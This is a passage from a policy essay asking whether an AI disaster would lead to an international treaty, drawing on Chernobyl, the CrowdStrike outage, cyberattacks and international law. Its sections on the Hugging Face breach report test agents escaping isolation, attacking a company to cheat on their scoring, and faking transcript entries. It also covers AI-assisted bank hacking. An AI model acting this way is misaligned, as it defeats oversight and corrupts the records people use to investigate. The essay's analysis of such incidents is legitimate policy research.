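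Quick treaties look more common than they are if we consider only the cases people often mention, because accidents that changed the law are easier to remember. Masson and colleagues provide a less selective sample, since they list earlier releases of ruthenium regardless of their political consequences. In 1957 a waste tank exploded at Mayak itself, contaminated a strip more than 100 kilometres long and forced more than 10,000 people from their homes. Releases followed at Windscale in Britain in 1973, at Tomsk-7 in 1993 and twice at La Hague in 2001. None of these accidents is known for having led to a quick treaty. Most were small, and the Soviet Union kept the first one secret, so a treaty was unlikely. They still suggest that Chernobyl was the exception among nuclear accidents.

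The conditions are also hard to separate. After Chernobyl, the same radioactive cloud caused the harm abroad, set off the Swedish instruments and led investigators to the reactor. An accident with one of these features will often have the others, so four or five cases cannot show which mattered. The study acknowledges that its conditions "overlap messily" and depend on the politics of the moment.

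Political alignment is also hard to measure before the result is known. The study calls it surprising that the Reagan administration, which was strongly opposed to regulation, championed a strong ozone treaty. If so, an observer in 1985 would have expected the United States to be an obstacle. If people can recognise political alignment only afterwards, it is of little use for predicting how governments will respond to an AI accident.

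Earlier accidents also shaped the responses to later ones. Three Mile Island led to the creation of INPO, which became the model for the World Association of Nuclear Operators after Chernobyl, and helped start work on the guidelines that made the 1986 conventions possible. Chernobyl led to the law that was already in force when Fukushima happened. It also led European countries to strengthen the monitoring networks that detected the 2017 ruthenium release, which might otherwise have gone largely unnoticed. The outcomes might have been different if the accidents had happened in a different order. An accident like Fukushima in 1979 might have led to a treaty on early warning, while one like Three Mile Island in 2011 would hardly have interested diplomats.

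The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which the study mentions in passing, complicates the pattern. The crisis ended without a nuclear explosion, so it spread no radiation abroad. Even so, Washington and Moscow agreed on an emergency hotline in June 1963 and on a treaty banning most nuclear tests that August, about ten months after the crisis. The study rightly presents these as narrow first steps towards later arms agreements, but the test ban was binding and came quickly after an event that had frightened the leaders involved. Harm abroad may therefore be only one way of making powerful governments want an agreement.

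The study fairly describes its findings as "a rough map of what might matter, not a predictive model". Although a handful of cases cannot establish a general claim, Fukushima is enough to refute the belief that any sufficiently terrible accident leads to a binding treaty. The ruthenium cloud shows that strong scientific evidence about where a release came from does not force a government to admit it. Both points matter for AI, where some people expect a disaster to be persuasive simply because it is a disaster.

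## Whether the harm would cross borders and be seen

Chernobyl harmed people in other countries who had no say in how the Soviet government ran its reactors. The wind carried iodine-131 and caesium-137 across Europe, rain washed them onto pastures, and cows passed the iodine into their milk. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so governments had only days to protect children, whose thyroid glands absorb iodine. Caesium-137 takes thirty years to lose half. The British government restricted the movement and slaughter of sheep in some upland areas in June 1986 and lifted the last restrictions only in 2012.

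Governments mostly had to rely on their own measurements of the fallout from Chernobyl. Nobody could see or smell it, but many countries had instruments that could detect it, and the substances they detected come almost entirely from nuclear reactions. So when the alarms went off in Sweden, officials could tell that something harmful had arrived and that a nuclear accident had probably released it. In May 1986 the European Community suspended imports of fresh food from the Soviet Union and several other East European countries.

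In an AI accident, people might notice the harm long before they learn that AI caused it. Millions of people would notice a power cut immediately, but they couldn't tell from the outage itself that AI was the cause.

The political scientist Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), studied how shocks like these, which he calls focusing events, get governments to deal with a problem. A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm, or suggests that greater harm is possible, and the harm is concentrated in one place or one group of people. The public and policymakers learn of it at about the same time, which gives officials little chance to deal with it quietly. Chernobyl met all of these conditions, the last because of the Swedish instruments.

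### The disasters people have in mind

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that made today's AI possible, compared a future AI disaster to Chernobyl in a Guardian interview published on 3 November 2026. *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout" Caused by AI* (Landymore, 2026) quotes his forecast: "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl". Hinton meant an attack on energy systems, by AI acting alone or by people using it, that "causes a massive brownout" (a drop in voltage across a power grid) and brings down power or the world's financial system for an extended period. Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency, reports that the financial outage would last a week and that Hinton was comparing the scale of the two crises.

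Hinton thought that the world could recover and that the shock would make leaders "sit up and take notice", though he specified "world leaders other than Trump". This is a large exception, because OpenAI, Anthropic and several of the other leading AI companies are American. In 1986, by contrast, the government that had caused the accident signed both conventions on the day they were adopted. Hinton also proposed a national remedy, an independent regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration that would test models before their release.

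AI companies are preparing for similar events. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported on 9 October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately rehearsing for the political reaction to a catastrophe. They thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that cut off financial services, internet connections, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told her they expected a major event within six to twelve months, that is, between April and October 2027. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company discusses a range of scenarios and does not treat them as inevitable.

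These forecasts are the opinions of people who know the technology well, and none of the reports explains how the dates were estimated. Security specialists disagree about the worst cases. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves using other software) could take over the internet and cause "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage". Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* contrasts this with the view of Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, who called the idea "far-fetched".

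AI could also do harm slowly. Khaama Press reports that Hinton warned of inequality and unemployment. ČT24's *Lídři v oblasti AI čekají na „AIpokalypsu“. Obávají se hněvu veřejnosti*, a Czech television report on the companies' plans, describes the fear that people will lose abilities and motivation once machines do everything better. No AI system has yet caused a disaster on the scale Hinton describes, so the entries below are judgements about what would probably happen.

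| Harm | Who would suffer abroad | When people would notice | What it would look like at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power cut | Neighbours on the same grid | Within seconds | A grid failure or sabotage |
| Banking or payments outage | Foreign customers, banks and suppliers | Within hours | A technical fault or a cyberattack |
| Internet disruption by AI agents | Users in most countries | Within hours | A cyberattack |
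| Failure of water supply | Few people, unless attackers hit several countries | Within a day or so | A fault at the local utility |
| Engineered pathogen | Eventually, people everywhere | After weeks | A natural outbreak |
| Fraud | Individuals in any country | One victim at a time | Ordinary crime |
| Lost jobs | Workers in countries that sell services abroad | After months or years, in statistics | A weak economy, or employers' decisions |
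| Gradual dependence on AI | Countries that rely on foreign models | Only when a model fails or its owner withdraws it | Ordinary modernisation |

#### Power, money and the internet

A blackout would be as sudden as Chernobyl but might not reach as far. Power grids connect neighbouring countries and end at the sea, so a grid failure in Japan would not cut power in other countries. An attack on finance would spread further, since a bank that cannot make payments soon causes problems for companies and other banks abroad. Hinton's scenario combines a blackout with an attack on finance, and the financial attack is the part that would harm people in distant countries.

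People would also have to recognise the blackout as an AI accident. On 28 April 2025 almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within seconds, and many people suspected a cyberattack. About seven weeks later the Spanish government reported that it had found no evidence of one and that excessive voltage on the grid had caused the blackout. If an AI system did cause a blackout, the public might discuss the wrong explanation for weeks. After the Chernobyl explosion, by contrast, the IAEA's Board called for drafts of two treaties within 25 days.

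When a person uses AI to do harm, it is even easier to overlook the AI. Curi describes a recent campaign against South Korean financial organisations, in which a hacker from China allegedly used AI tools built on Chinese models, including DeepSeek, to steal the data of tens of thousands of bank customers. According to the security company CrowdStrike, the hacker then asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where to sell the data. This was clearly an international AI incident, since the victims were in one country, the alleged attacker was from another and the models came from two. But it can also be accurately described as a bank theft, which police already know how to handle.

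The public would be most likely to blame AI if agents did the damage without anyone instructing them to, as in the breach of the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. There would be no human attacker to blame, although the company that ran the agents would still have to admit that they were its own. ČT24 reports that in October Anthropic described how AI systems might soon copy themselves across the internet in a way nobody could stop. If that happened, the harm would cross borders more thoroughly than fallout, because the copies would run on computers in many countries. It would also have no single location that foreign governments could point to, as they did with Chernobyl.

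Of the possible AI disasters, an engineered pathogen would probably do the most harm and be the hardest to trace to AI. People would fall ill in many countries, and governments would respond as they did to COVID-19 in 2020. An investigation into whether somebody had designed the pathogen, and whether AI had helped, would come much later.

#### Harms without a date

Fraud, lost jobs and dependence on AI can cross borders. A criminal can use AI to imitate a relative's voice in a call to another continent, and a company in London that replaces its call centre with software may put people in Manila out of work. Together, these harms could be greater than those of a week of blackouts. But each victim suffers separately, the losses appear in crime figures and employment surveys, and economists will disagree about how much of them to attribute to AI. None of this is a focusing event under Birkland's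 definition, because people do not all learn of it at once.

A slow harm can still lead to a treaty. Damage to the ozone layer did, because the discovery of the hole gave it something like a date and a place. An unexpected statistic could do the same for AI, such as a sudden collapse in employment in one occupation across several countries. But it would have to be much harder to dispute than most economic statistics. Scientists could measure ozone directly, whereas nobody can directly measure how many people would have had jobs if companies had not bought AI.

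Dependence on AI can build slowly and then lead to a sudden failure. If hospitals, banks and airlines come to rely on the same few AI models, one bad change to a model could disable many of them at once. No AI model has caused such an outage yet, but a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software did in July 2024.

### The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers of Falcon, a program that checks computers for signs of attack. Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so that it can monitor everything the computer does. The update made Falcon try to read memory it was not allowed to access, which crashed Windows. Many machines crashed again each time they restarted. Customers had no way to delay this kind of update.

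CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the crashed machines by hand, one at a time. By 09:45, less than six hours after the file went out, the chief executive, George Kurtz, had said publicly that his company's update was the cause and that there had been no attack.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update had disabled 8.5 million machines, less than one per cent of those running Windows. Microsoft said the effects were so broad because the companies that use CrowdStrike run many critical services. Doan and Day (2024) reported the figure under the headline *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft Windows devices*, which gives a fair idea of the mood.

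Airlines cancelled 5,078 flights that day, 4.6 per cent of those scheduled worldwide. Delta Air Lines did not return to normal until 25 July, after cancelling more than 7,000 flights and disrupting the journeys of 1.3 million people. Hospitals in several countries postponed operations, most family doctors' practices in England had trouble with their systems, and the emergency telephone line failed across New Hampshire. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had lost about 5.4 billion dollars, and that insurance would cover only 10 to 20 per cent of it. The risk modelling company Kovrr estimated the cost to the British economy at between 1.7 and 2.3 billion pounds.

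#### What governments did about it

States adopted no treaty in response to the CrowdStrike outage. Most of the international co-operation in the first days was between companies. Microsoft worked with CrowdStrike, Google and Amazon on repairs and sent hundreds of engineers to help customers. In the United States, a congressional subcommittee questioned a CrowdStrike executive in September, the Department of Transportation investigated how Delta treated its passengers, and Delta sued CrowdStrike.

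The UN General Assembly adopted a convention against cybercrime on 24 December 2024, five months after the CrowdStrike outage, but the convention was not a response to the outage. The General Assembly had set up the committee to negotiate the convention in 2019, and the convention deals with crimes, whereas CrowdStrike caused the outage by mistake.

The CrowdStrike outage is a useful test because its harm crossed borders and was widely seen. It also combined foreign victims with a missing rule, which seemed to be what distinguished Chernobyl from Three Mile Island. No treaty required a state to warn others about dangerous software made by a company on its territory. But hardly anyone minded, because CrowdStrike admitted its mistake within hours and told its customers how to repair their machines. In 1986, Soviet silence had made a duty to report the obvious answer. If an AI company were as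 prompt and open as CrowdStrike after an accident, it might unintentionally remove one reason for a treaty.

The harm also crossed borders differently from fallout. Wind carried Chernobyl's radioactive cloud to countries that had nothing to do with Soviet reactors, whereas CrowdStrike's faulty update reached only computers running its software. Daily life continued almost as usual in China, which has tried to become self-sufficient in information technology. Russia and Iran, which sanctions prevent from buying much American technology, reported no disruption. These three governments, which would matter in any negotiation on technology, therefore had little to complain about. The victims had contracts with CrowdStrike, and its standard terms limited what it owed them to the fees they had paid.

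The harm from an AI accident might or might not cross borders. If a widely used American model failed, the failure would mostly hurt the model's customers and the people who rely on them, and China might again escape. Agents that attack other people's systems can harm people who aren't customers, so the damage would be closer to Chernobyl's fallout.

#### The reply that nobody died

People who expect an AI disaster to lead to a treaty can answer that the outage was too mild to count. Flights resumed, and the outage is not known to have caused deaths on anything like Chernobyl's scale. Hinton's scenario would last a week or longer and could be much deadlier. When a winter storm cut power to millions of homes in Texas in February 2021, the state counted 246 deaths, most of them from the cold.

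This reply is partly right, but Chernobyl's own death toll was small when governments negotiated the conventions. The explosion and acute radiation sickness had killed about thirty people by then, all in the Soviet Union and nearly all plant workers and firefighters. Russell's figure of around four thousand is an estimate of deaths over the following decades. A large financial loss clearly does not produce a treaty by itself. Even after allowing for inflation, Kovrr's estimate for Britain alone is probably as high as what West European governments together thought they had lost from Chernobyl, though neither figure is precise.

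Fear of what might come next explains the difference better. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perception of Risk* (1987) that people react to an accident partly as a signal about the future. A train crash that kills many people may cause little alarm beyond the victims' families, because people understand trains. A small accident in an unfamiliar and dreaded technology can have enormous consequences if people take it as a sign of worse to come. In May 1986, parents in Munich or Stockholm did not know whether the milk would harm their children. Travellers in July 2024 were furious, but they knew that a computer had crashed and would be fixed.

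An AI disaster could be a signal in Slovic's sense, which would make it more likely than the CrowdStrike outage to lead to a treaty. Many people already fear AI, and a blackout caused by agents that nobody had told to attack would suggest that it could happen again on a larger scale. But people would have to know that AI was responsible. If they took the blackout for something familiar, such as a grid failure or another hacking case, they would learn little about AI even from a terrible week without electricity.

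#### Who is ready to use the shock

Birkland's study of American disasters suggests that the reaction also depends on whether organized groups are already pressing for change. He compared how much attention Congress paid to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents after they happened. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska, and the following year Congress passed a law on oil spills after more than a decade of argument over liability. Environmental groups had been pressing for stricter rules long before the accident. Hurricanes often did more damage, but no comparable group of experts and campaigners was focused on them, and Congress mostly responded with relief money. Birkland also found that after an event some groups try to widen the argument about it while others try to contain it.

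The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 resembled the hurricanes in that few people were campaigning for an international rule on software updates. More people are campaigning for rules on AI. Curi lists proposals by Democrats in Congress to ban superintelligence or pause advanced development, and a bipartisan bill that would require a kill switch on advanced AI systems. These are proposals for American law, though. The AI companies' planners expect Democrats to move fast against AI after a catastrophe, and are concentrating on educating members of Congress to influence whatever legislation follows. One Democratic aide told Curi that Washington had managed to co-operate during the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19. Both sides are preparing for a domestic response, like the one to Three Mile Island, rather than an international one.

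## Whether the cause could be established and accepted

A disaster puts pressure on a particular government only once others agree on where it came from. In April 1986 this took less than a day. Staff at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant first suspected a leak there, until stations elsewhere in Sweden and in neighbouring countries also reported high readings. The fallout contained caesium-134, which builds up over months in reactor fuel and hardly forms in a nuclear explosion, so scientists could rule out a weapon. Meteorologists traced the previous days' winds back to the western Soviet Union. Officials in Moscow at first told Swedish diplomats they knew of no accident, but Soviet television announced one that evening.

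It took much longer to establish why the reactor had exploded. At the IAEA meeting that began on 25 August, the Soviet delegation, led by the chemist Valery Legasov, spent hours explaining the accident to foreign experts. It mainly blamed the operators, who had disabled safety systems during a test. The IAEA's safety advisers largely adopted this account, but in 1992 they gave more weight to the reactor's design. The control rods, which operators insert to shut the reactor down, could briefly raise the power instead, and Soviet specialists had known this since 1983.

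The explanation of the accident that governments accepted in 1986 was partly wrong, but the drafters of the two treaties did not need it, because it was clear who ran the plant and nobody seriously thought that Moscow had contaminated its neighbours on purpose.

### What investigators would have to find out

After an AI disaster, governments could disagree about which system acted, who was running it, and whether the event was an accident, a crime or a state operation.

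The victim of a cyberattack usually has records of what the intruder did on its computers and when. It may infer from the speed and number of the actions that an AI system was involved. It usually can't tell which one, because a command looks the same whichever model issued it. An AI agent also has at least two parts, a model and a harness (the software that gives the model its tools and breaks a task into steps), and different companies may have made them.

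Even if investigators identify the model, they may not know who was using it. The Chernobyl reactor stood in one place and had one operator, whereas millions of customers use a popular AI model at once. If it is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, it also runs on computers its developer knows nothing about.

Whether the event was an accident, a crime or a state operation depends on what people told the system to do and what they wanted from it, and the victim's records rarely contain either. The answer matters for a treaty because it determines which officials deal with the event. Regulators handle accidents, police handle crimes, and foreign and defence ministries handle attacks by other states. Governments that regard an event as espionage are unlikely to respond with a treaty on AI safety.

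### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It ran them as agents in an environment it had tried to isolate from the internet, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. The agents got out and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages on a board they were not supposed to have, and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

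The dates below come mostly from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date | What happened | Who held the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. | Hugging Face had traces of the intrusion. OpenAI had the agents' own records but had not noticed the attack. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that autonomous AI agents had attacked it, and said it had informed law enforcement. | Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events but did not know which model was responsible. |
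| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. | Each company still had half of the evidence. |
| 19 July | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents' behaviour on its own network. | OpenAI had evidence of misbehaviour but saw no link to Hugging Face. |
| 20 July | The companies compared stolen credentials, and OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. | Both companies, for the first time, had enough to connect the two events. |
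| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role. | The public had the companies' statements. |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its technical report, and outside investigators published theirs. | OpenAI kept the full records. The investigators had studied a large selection. |

Nine days after the attack on Hugging Face began, OpenAI discovered, partly by luck, that its own agents were responsible. While cleaning up its network, OpenAI found credentials belonging to Hugging Face users and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them because of the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that this reply was how OpenAI learned it was responsible. (He dates OpenAI's first enquiry to 16 July, a day earlier than the company does.) Hugging Face's own findings also included the name of an OpenAI server,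 so it might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI on its own.

However, Hugging Face had been looking for a human attacker. It said in its disclosure that the attacker might have used a commercial model tricked into ignoring its safety rules, or an open-weight model without any, and it had gone to law enforcement. Five days later, the attack turned out to be a laboratory accident. Hugging Face was also unusually well prepared, since its business is AI. It used its own AI agents to analyse the log in hours rather than days, although it had to switch to an open-weight model because the commercial ones refused to process the attacker's commands. A hospital or a water company would probably have taken longer to realise that AI was involved.

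OpenAI could have acted earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. On 27 June, for instance, an alert led staff to the agents' unusual activity, but they decided there was no need to stop the test. The developer of a dangerous system may have the evidence and still not understand it, which is much the same excuse the Soviet government gave in 1986.

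#### How independent the investigation was

According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's report had 37 pages and the outside investigators' report had 91. Two of the investigators worked for METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days without pay from the company. They read, or had software read, about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and concluded that about 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

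OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. It agreed to seven questions and a period ending on 13 July, which left out the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own network. The investigators could request data but could not search the company's systems or run the research model. OpenAI also had the right to remove any non-public information from their report. Wijk and colleagues wrote that, except where noted, the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

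The records also had weaknesses that no reactor's instruments have. The agents had been looking for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked entries. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out more convincing ones. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

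None of this casts doubt on the investigators' main conclusions. OpenAI had good reason to prefer a different culprit, and Hugging Face's records matched OpenAI's. But Hugging Face is based in New York, so no foreign government had to decide whether to believe an American company's account of an attack on its own citizens. If the agents had shut down a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing might have asked why OpenAI had chosen the investigators' questions and documents, and whether it had really been running a test.

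### The South Korean bank attacks

The attacks on South Korean banks in late September and early October 2026 were harder to attribute. The Korea Times' *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026) reports that they affected at least five lenders. Shinhan Bank said the hackers had obtained data on about 25,000 customers, including their incomes and loan limits. On 6 October President Lee Jae Myung told his cabinet that there were signs of AI use, and the next day CrowdStrike published its findings about the attacker.

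CrowdStrike thought, with "moderate confidence", that the attacker spoke Chinese and probably wanted money. The attacker had used ARTEX, a free Chinese harness for testing computer security, mostly with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In separate sessions of Anthropic's Claude Code, the attacker also used a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and one from Elon Musk's xAI. Five developers in at least two countries had therefore supplied some of the attacker's tools, and each could say that it had not carried out the attack.

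The most personal clue came from a request to write a CV. The person gave their age as 26 and named a university and a town in Guangdong province, but had earlier entered a birth date that would make them 19. CrowdStrike said the details probably belonged to the attacker but could not definitively identify anyone, according to The Straits Times' *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* (2026). South Korean police had found 28 internet addresses connected with the attacks, most of them used to hide the attacker's real location. They were still considering whether an individual or an organised group was responsible.

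CrowdStrike got much of its evidence because the attacker was careless. Punto Informatico's *Hacker usa l'AI per attaccare le banche, ma Claude lo tradisce*, an Italian report on the case, describes folders the attacker had left publicly accessible on a server in Hong Kong, including the history of the Claude Code sessions. Even these files did not show how much of the attack the AI had carried out by itself. A CrowdStrike executive thought the attacker probably could not have done it without AI.

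The suspect's apparent nationality is also weak evidence of who was behind the attack. In The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026), Lim Jong-in, a professor at Korea University, warned against blaming China because of a Chinese tool, since anyone can download and modify some Chinese models. Later that month, hackers whom CrowdStrike links to China used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries and American defence companies. CrowdStrike considers that campaign separate from the bank attacks, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*. If an apparent thief and a group linked to a state use the same software within weeks of each other, the software does not help to tell a crime from a state operation.

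iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that the developer, who uses the name Autumn-27, withdrew ARTEX in October because of its misuse, but copies are still circulating. Developers can't recall open-weight models either, and when attackers run one on their own computers, its developer has no record of what they asked it to do.

South Korean officials concentrated on the organisations within their reach. A parliamentary committee summoned the heads of five banks to a hearing. By early November the intelligence service was preparing emergency inspections of some 2,100 government agencies, according to The Korea Times' *Wave of cyber breaches exposes growing risks to Korea's digital economy* (2026). These steps were sensible, since the attackers had got in through poorly protected secondary systems, and South Korea could take them without first establishing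 who was to blame.

South Korean police did better when the suspects lived in South Korea. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seven arrested for using generative AI to hack 90 organizations* describes a group accused of stealing 8.2 million records, whose alleged leader relied heavily on AI. Police arrested all seven suspects within about four months of opening the investigation. Using AI did not protect the group, probably because police could search homes and seize computers, which they cannot do in Guangdong without Chinese help.

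### Disputed causes and diplomacy

The WannaCry attack of May 2017 gives an idea of what happens when the accused government denies responsibility. The program locked a computer's files and demanded a ransom. It spread by itself to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced English hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. Within days, security researchers noticed similarities to the earlier work of Lazarus, a hacking group associated with North Korea. In June the Washington Post reported that an American intelligence agency had also linked the attack to North Korea, with moderate confidence. But the United States did not formally accuse North Korea until December, seven months after the attack, and several allies then supported the accusation.

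The delay was probably as much political as technical, because a government that accuses another has to decide what to do next. The United States later charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok. North Korea denies that he exists, according to HuffPost Greece's *Park Jin Hyok*.

Blame for WannaCry was also divided, much as it is with open-weight models. The attack spread through a flaw in Windows, using a technique that the US National Security Agency had developed and other hackers had stolen and published. Microsoft had released a repair two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, criticised governments for hoarding such techniques. He had proposed a "Digital Geneva Convention" to protect civilians from state cyberattacks in February 2017, so the idea of a treaty already existed when the attack came, but no such treaty followed.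 In June 2017 a group of government experts at the United Nations even failed to agree on a non-binding report about how international law applies to cyber operations. They disagreed mainly about self-defence and countermeasures rather than about WannaCry, so a quick and undisputed attribution might not have helped them much.

COVID-19 did far more harm than WannaCry, and governments still disagree about its origin. In April 2020 Australia called for an independent inquiry. China soon imposed heavy tariffs on Australian barley and suspended some beef imports, though it officially gave other reasons. In 2021 a joint team from the World Health Organization (WHO) and China judged a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely", but the WHO's director-general said the question needed more investigation. In June 2025 the WHO's scientific advisers concluded that most of the available evidence pointed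 to an animal origin. They could not rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not shared early virus sequences or information about work at laboratories in Wuhan.

This resembles the dispute over the ruthenium cloud of 2017, in that the government with the best evidence decided who could see it. The effect on diplomacy is less clear. Governments decided in December 2021 to negotiate a treaty on pandemics and adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, without the United States, which had left the talks that January. The agreement cannot open for signature until governments adopt an annex on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines that companies develop from them, and it then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force. Negotiators were supposed to finish the annex by May 2026, so even on schedule, governments could not have begun to sign until six years after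 the pandemic started.

The dispute over the virus's origin was probably a minor cause of this slowness. The hardest arguments were about money, technology and vaccines. Poorer countries did not want to hand over samples without a guaranteed share of the vaccines, and countries with large pharmaceutical industries did not want to force companies to provide them. These disagreements would have existed even if everybody had known where the virus came from.

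The uncertainty probably had more influence on what the agreement says. If investigators had proved that the virus escaped from a laboratory, governments would have found it hard to avoid discussing laboratory inspections. The agreement gives no outside body the right to inspect laboratories. The 1986 negotiators could likewise leave out the design of Soviet reactors because their treaties dealt only with warning and help.

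So a disputed cause would not necessarily prevent every AI treaty. Governments could agree to warn each other about dangerous AI incidents while still arguing about what caused the last one, provided they accepted that AI had been involved. They would find it much harder to agree on limits to what companies may build, because a government whose companies had been accused could reply that the attackers were criminals misusing an ordinary product.

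### What a willing developer can do

Companies that run AI models on their own computers can keep far more detailed records than a reactor's operators could in 1986. In the Hugging Face case, the records included the agents' instructions and the reasoning the models wrote before acting. Investigators could see that the agents had been told to solve their tasks only in the intended way, and had understood that the attack was outside their task. Detectives rarely have such good evidence of what a human hacker was thinking. So if a leading company loses control of its own agents and wants the truth to come out, attribution could take only days.

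METR wants this kind of openness to become normal. It has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. It argues that independent researchers should lead or review investigations of the worst cases, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It also wants those researchers to be able to run the models involved and study the training data, neither of which the investigators could do at OpenAI.

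However, a developer may not be willing to disclose its role. The breach in July killed nobody and did not affect OpenAI's customers, and Hugging Face already had matching evidence when OpenAI discovered its own role. After a blackout that killed hundreds of people, a company would face ruinous lawsuits and perhaps criminal charges, and its lawyers would probably advise it to say as little as possible. Its government might also classify the records, especially if the model was doing military work. Disclosure can also be slower than it was in July. Australia did not say until September that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health portal in June, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea's Lee Jae Myung says AI appears to have been used*.

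If the developer or its government refused to open the records, foreign investigators would have to work from the victims' data. They might still reach a convincing conclusion, as Masson and colleagues did about the ruthenium. But Russia denied their conclusion, and no other government had the right to go and look.

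## Whether a state would answer for a private company's AI

The Soviet government owned the reactor at Chernobyl and could sign the two 1986 treaties. Private companies develop most of the leading AI models, and a company can't sign a treaty. So even if investigators proved that an American or Chinese company's model had caused a disaster, perhaps no government would have to answer for it.

Part of this objection is wrong, because many treaties deal with private businesses by obliging states to control the businesses under their authority. It is harder to say whether governments would want such a treaty when they could complain to the company instead.

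### Private operators in the 1986 treaty

The Early Notification Convention requires a state to give warning of a nuclear accident whether the plant is private or state-owned. Article 1 extends to "persons or legal entities under its jurisdiction or control" (text from the Centre for International Law). Private companies ran many of the reactors in the United States, West Germany and Japan in 1986, so a treaty covering only government reactors would have missed much of the industry. When the privately run Fukushima plant melted down in 2011, the Japanese government informed the IAEA.

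The duty also applies wherever the accident happens. Article 1 covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", and even radioactive power sources in spacecraft. This is a useful precedent for AI, since a company may run its model in a data centre abroad.

However, a government can pass on a warning only if it knows about the accident. Nuclear regulators know every power reactor in their country and can close a plant whose operator hides something. Few governments have comparable powers over AI developers. A treaty that copied article 1 word for word would work only if governments also made their companies report to them, as some are beginning to do.

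### What a state owes for harm it did not cause

The best-known case about a private company's harm abroad began in the 1920s, when sulphur dioxide from a company's smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, Canada, drifted down the Columbia valley and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. The American farmers had no easy way to sue the company, so their government took the matter up with Canada's.

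In 1935 the two governments signed a convention in which Canada agreed to pay 350,000 dollars for past damage and to let three arbitrators decide the remaining questions. In 1941 the arbitrators held that a state may not allow its territory to be used to cause injury by fumes in another state, if the consequences are serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. They found Canada responsible under international law for the smelter's conduct and limited how much sulphur the smelter could release in different weather.

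The Trail Smelter arbitration shows that a state can answer for a company it does not own. But Canada agreed to it voluntarily, and the dispute took about fifteen years. Canada may also have seen some advantage in the principle, because smoke from Detroit was blowing into Ontario.

The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts and clarifies international law, finished its articles on state responsibility in 2001. Under these articles, a state is responsible for the conduct of its officials and agencies. It is responsible for private people or companies only in special cases, mainly if it instructed, directed or controlled them, or later adopted their conduct as its own. Registering or regulating a company is not enough. The United States would therefore not be responsible for everything an OpenAI model did, though it might be responsible for what the model did while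 carrying out an American military operation.

The Commission's articles on preventing transboundary harm are more relevant to accidents. They apply to lawful activities that carry a risk of significant harm abroad, including a small chance of disaster. The state where the activity takes place must require prior authorisation, have the risk assessed and notify the states likely to be affected. In an emergency it must warn them without delay. It may withhold information vital to its national security or to protecting industrial secrets. A state with jurisdiction over an AI company would want to do so.

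The underlying duty, which lawyers call due diligence, requires a state to take reasonable care to prevent serious harm abroad, and more care if the activity is more dangerous, but does not require it to succeed. If a government had inspected a company properly and the company still caused a disaster, the government might have broken no rule. The victims would then need another way to get compensation.

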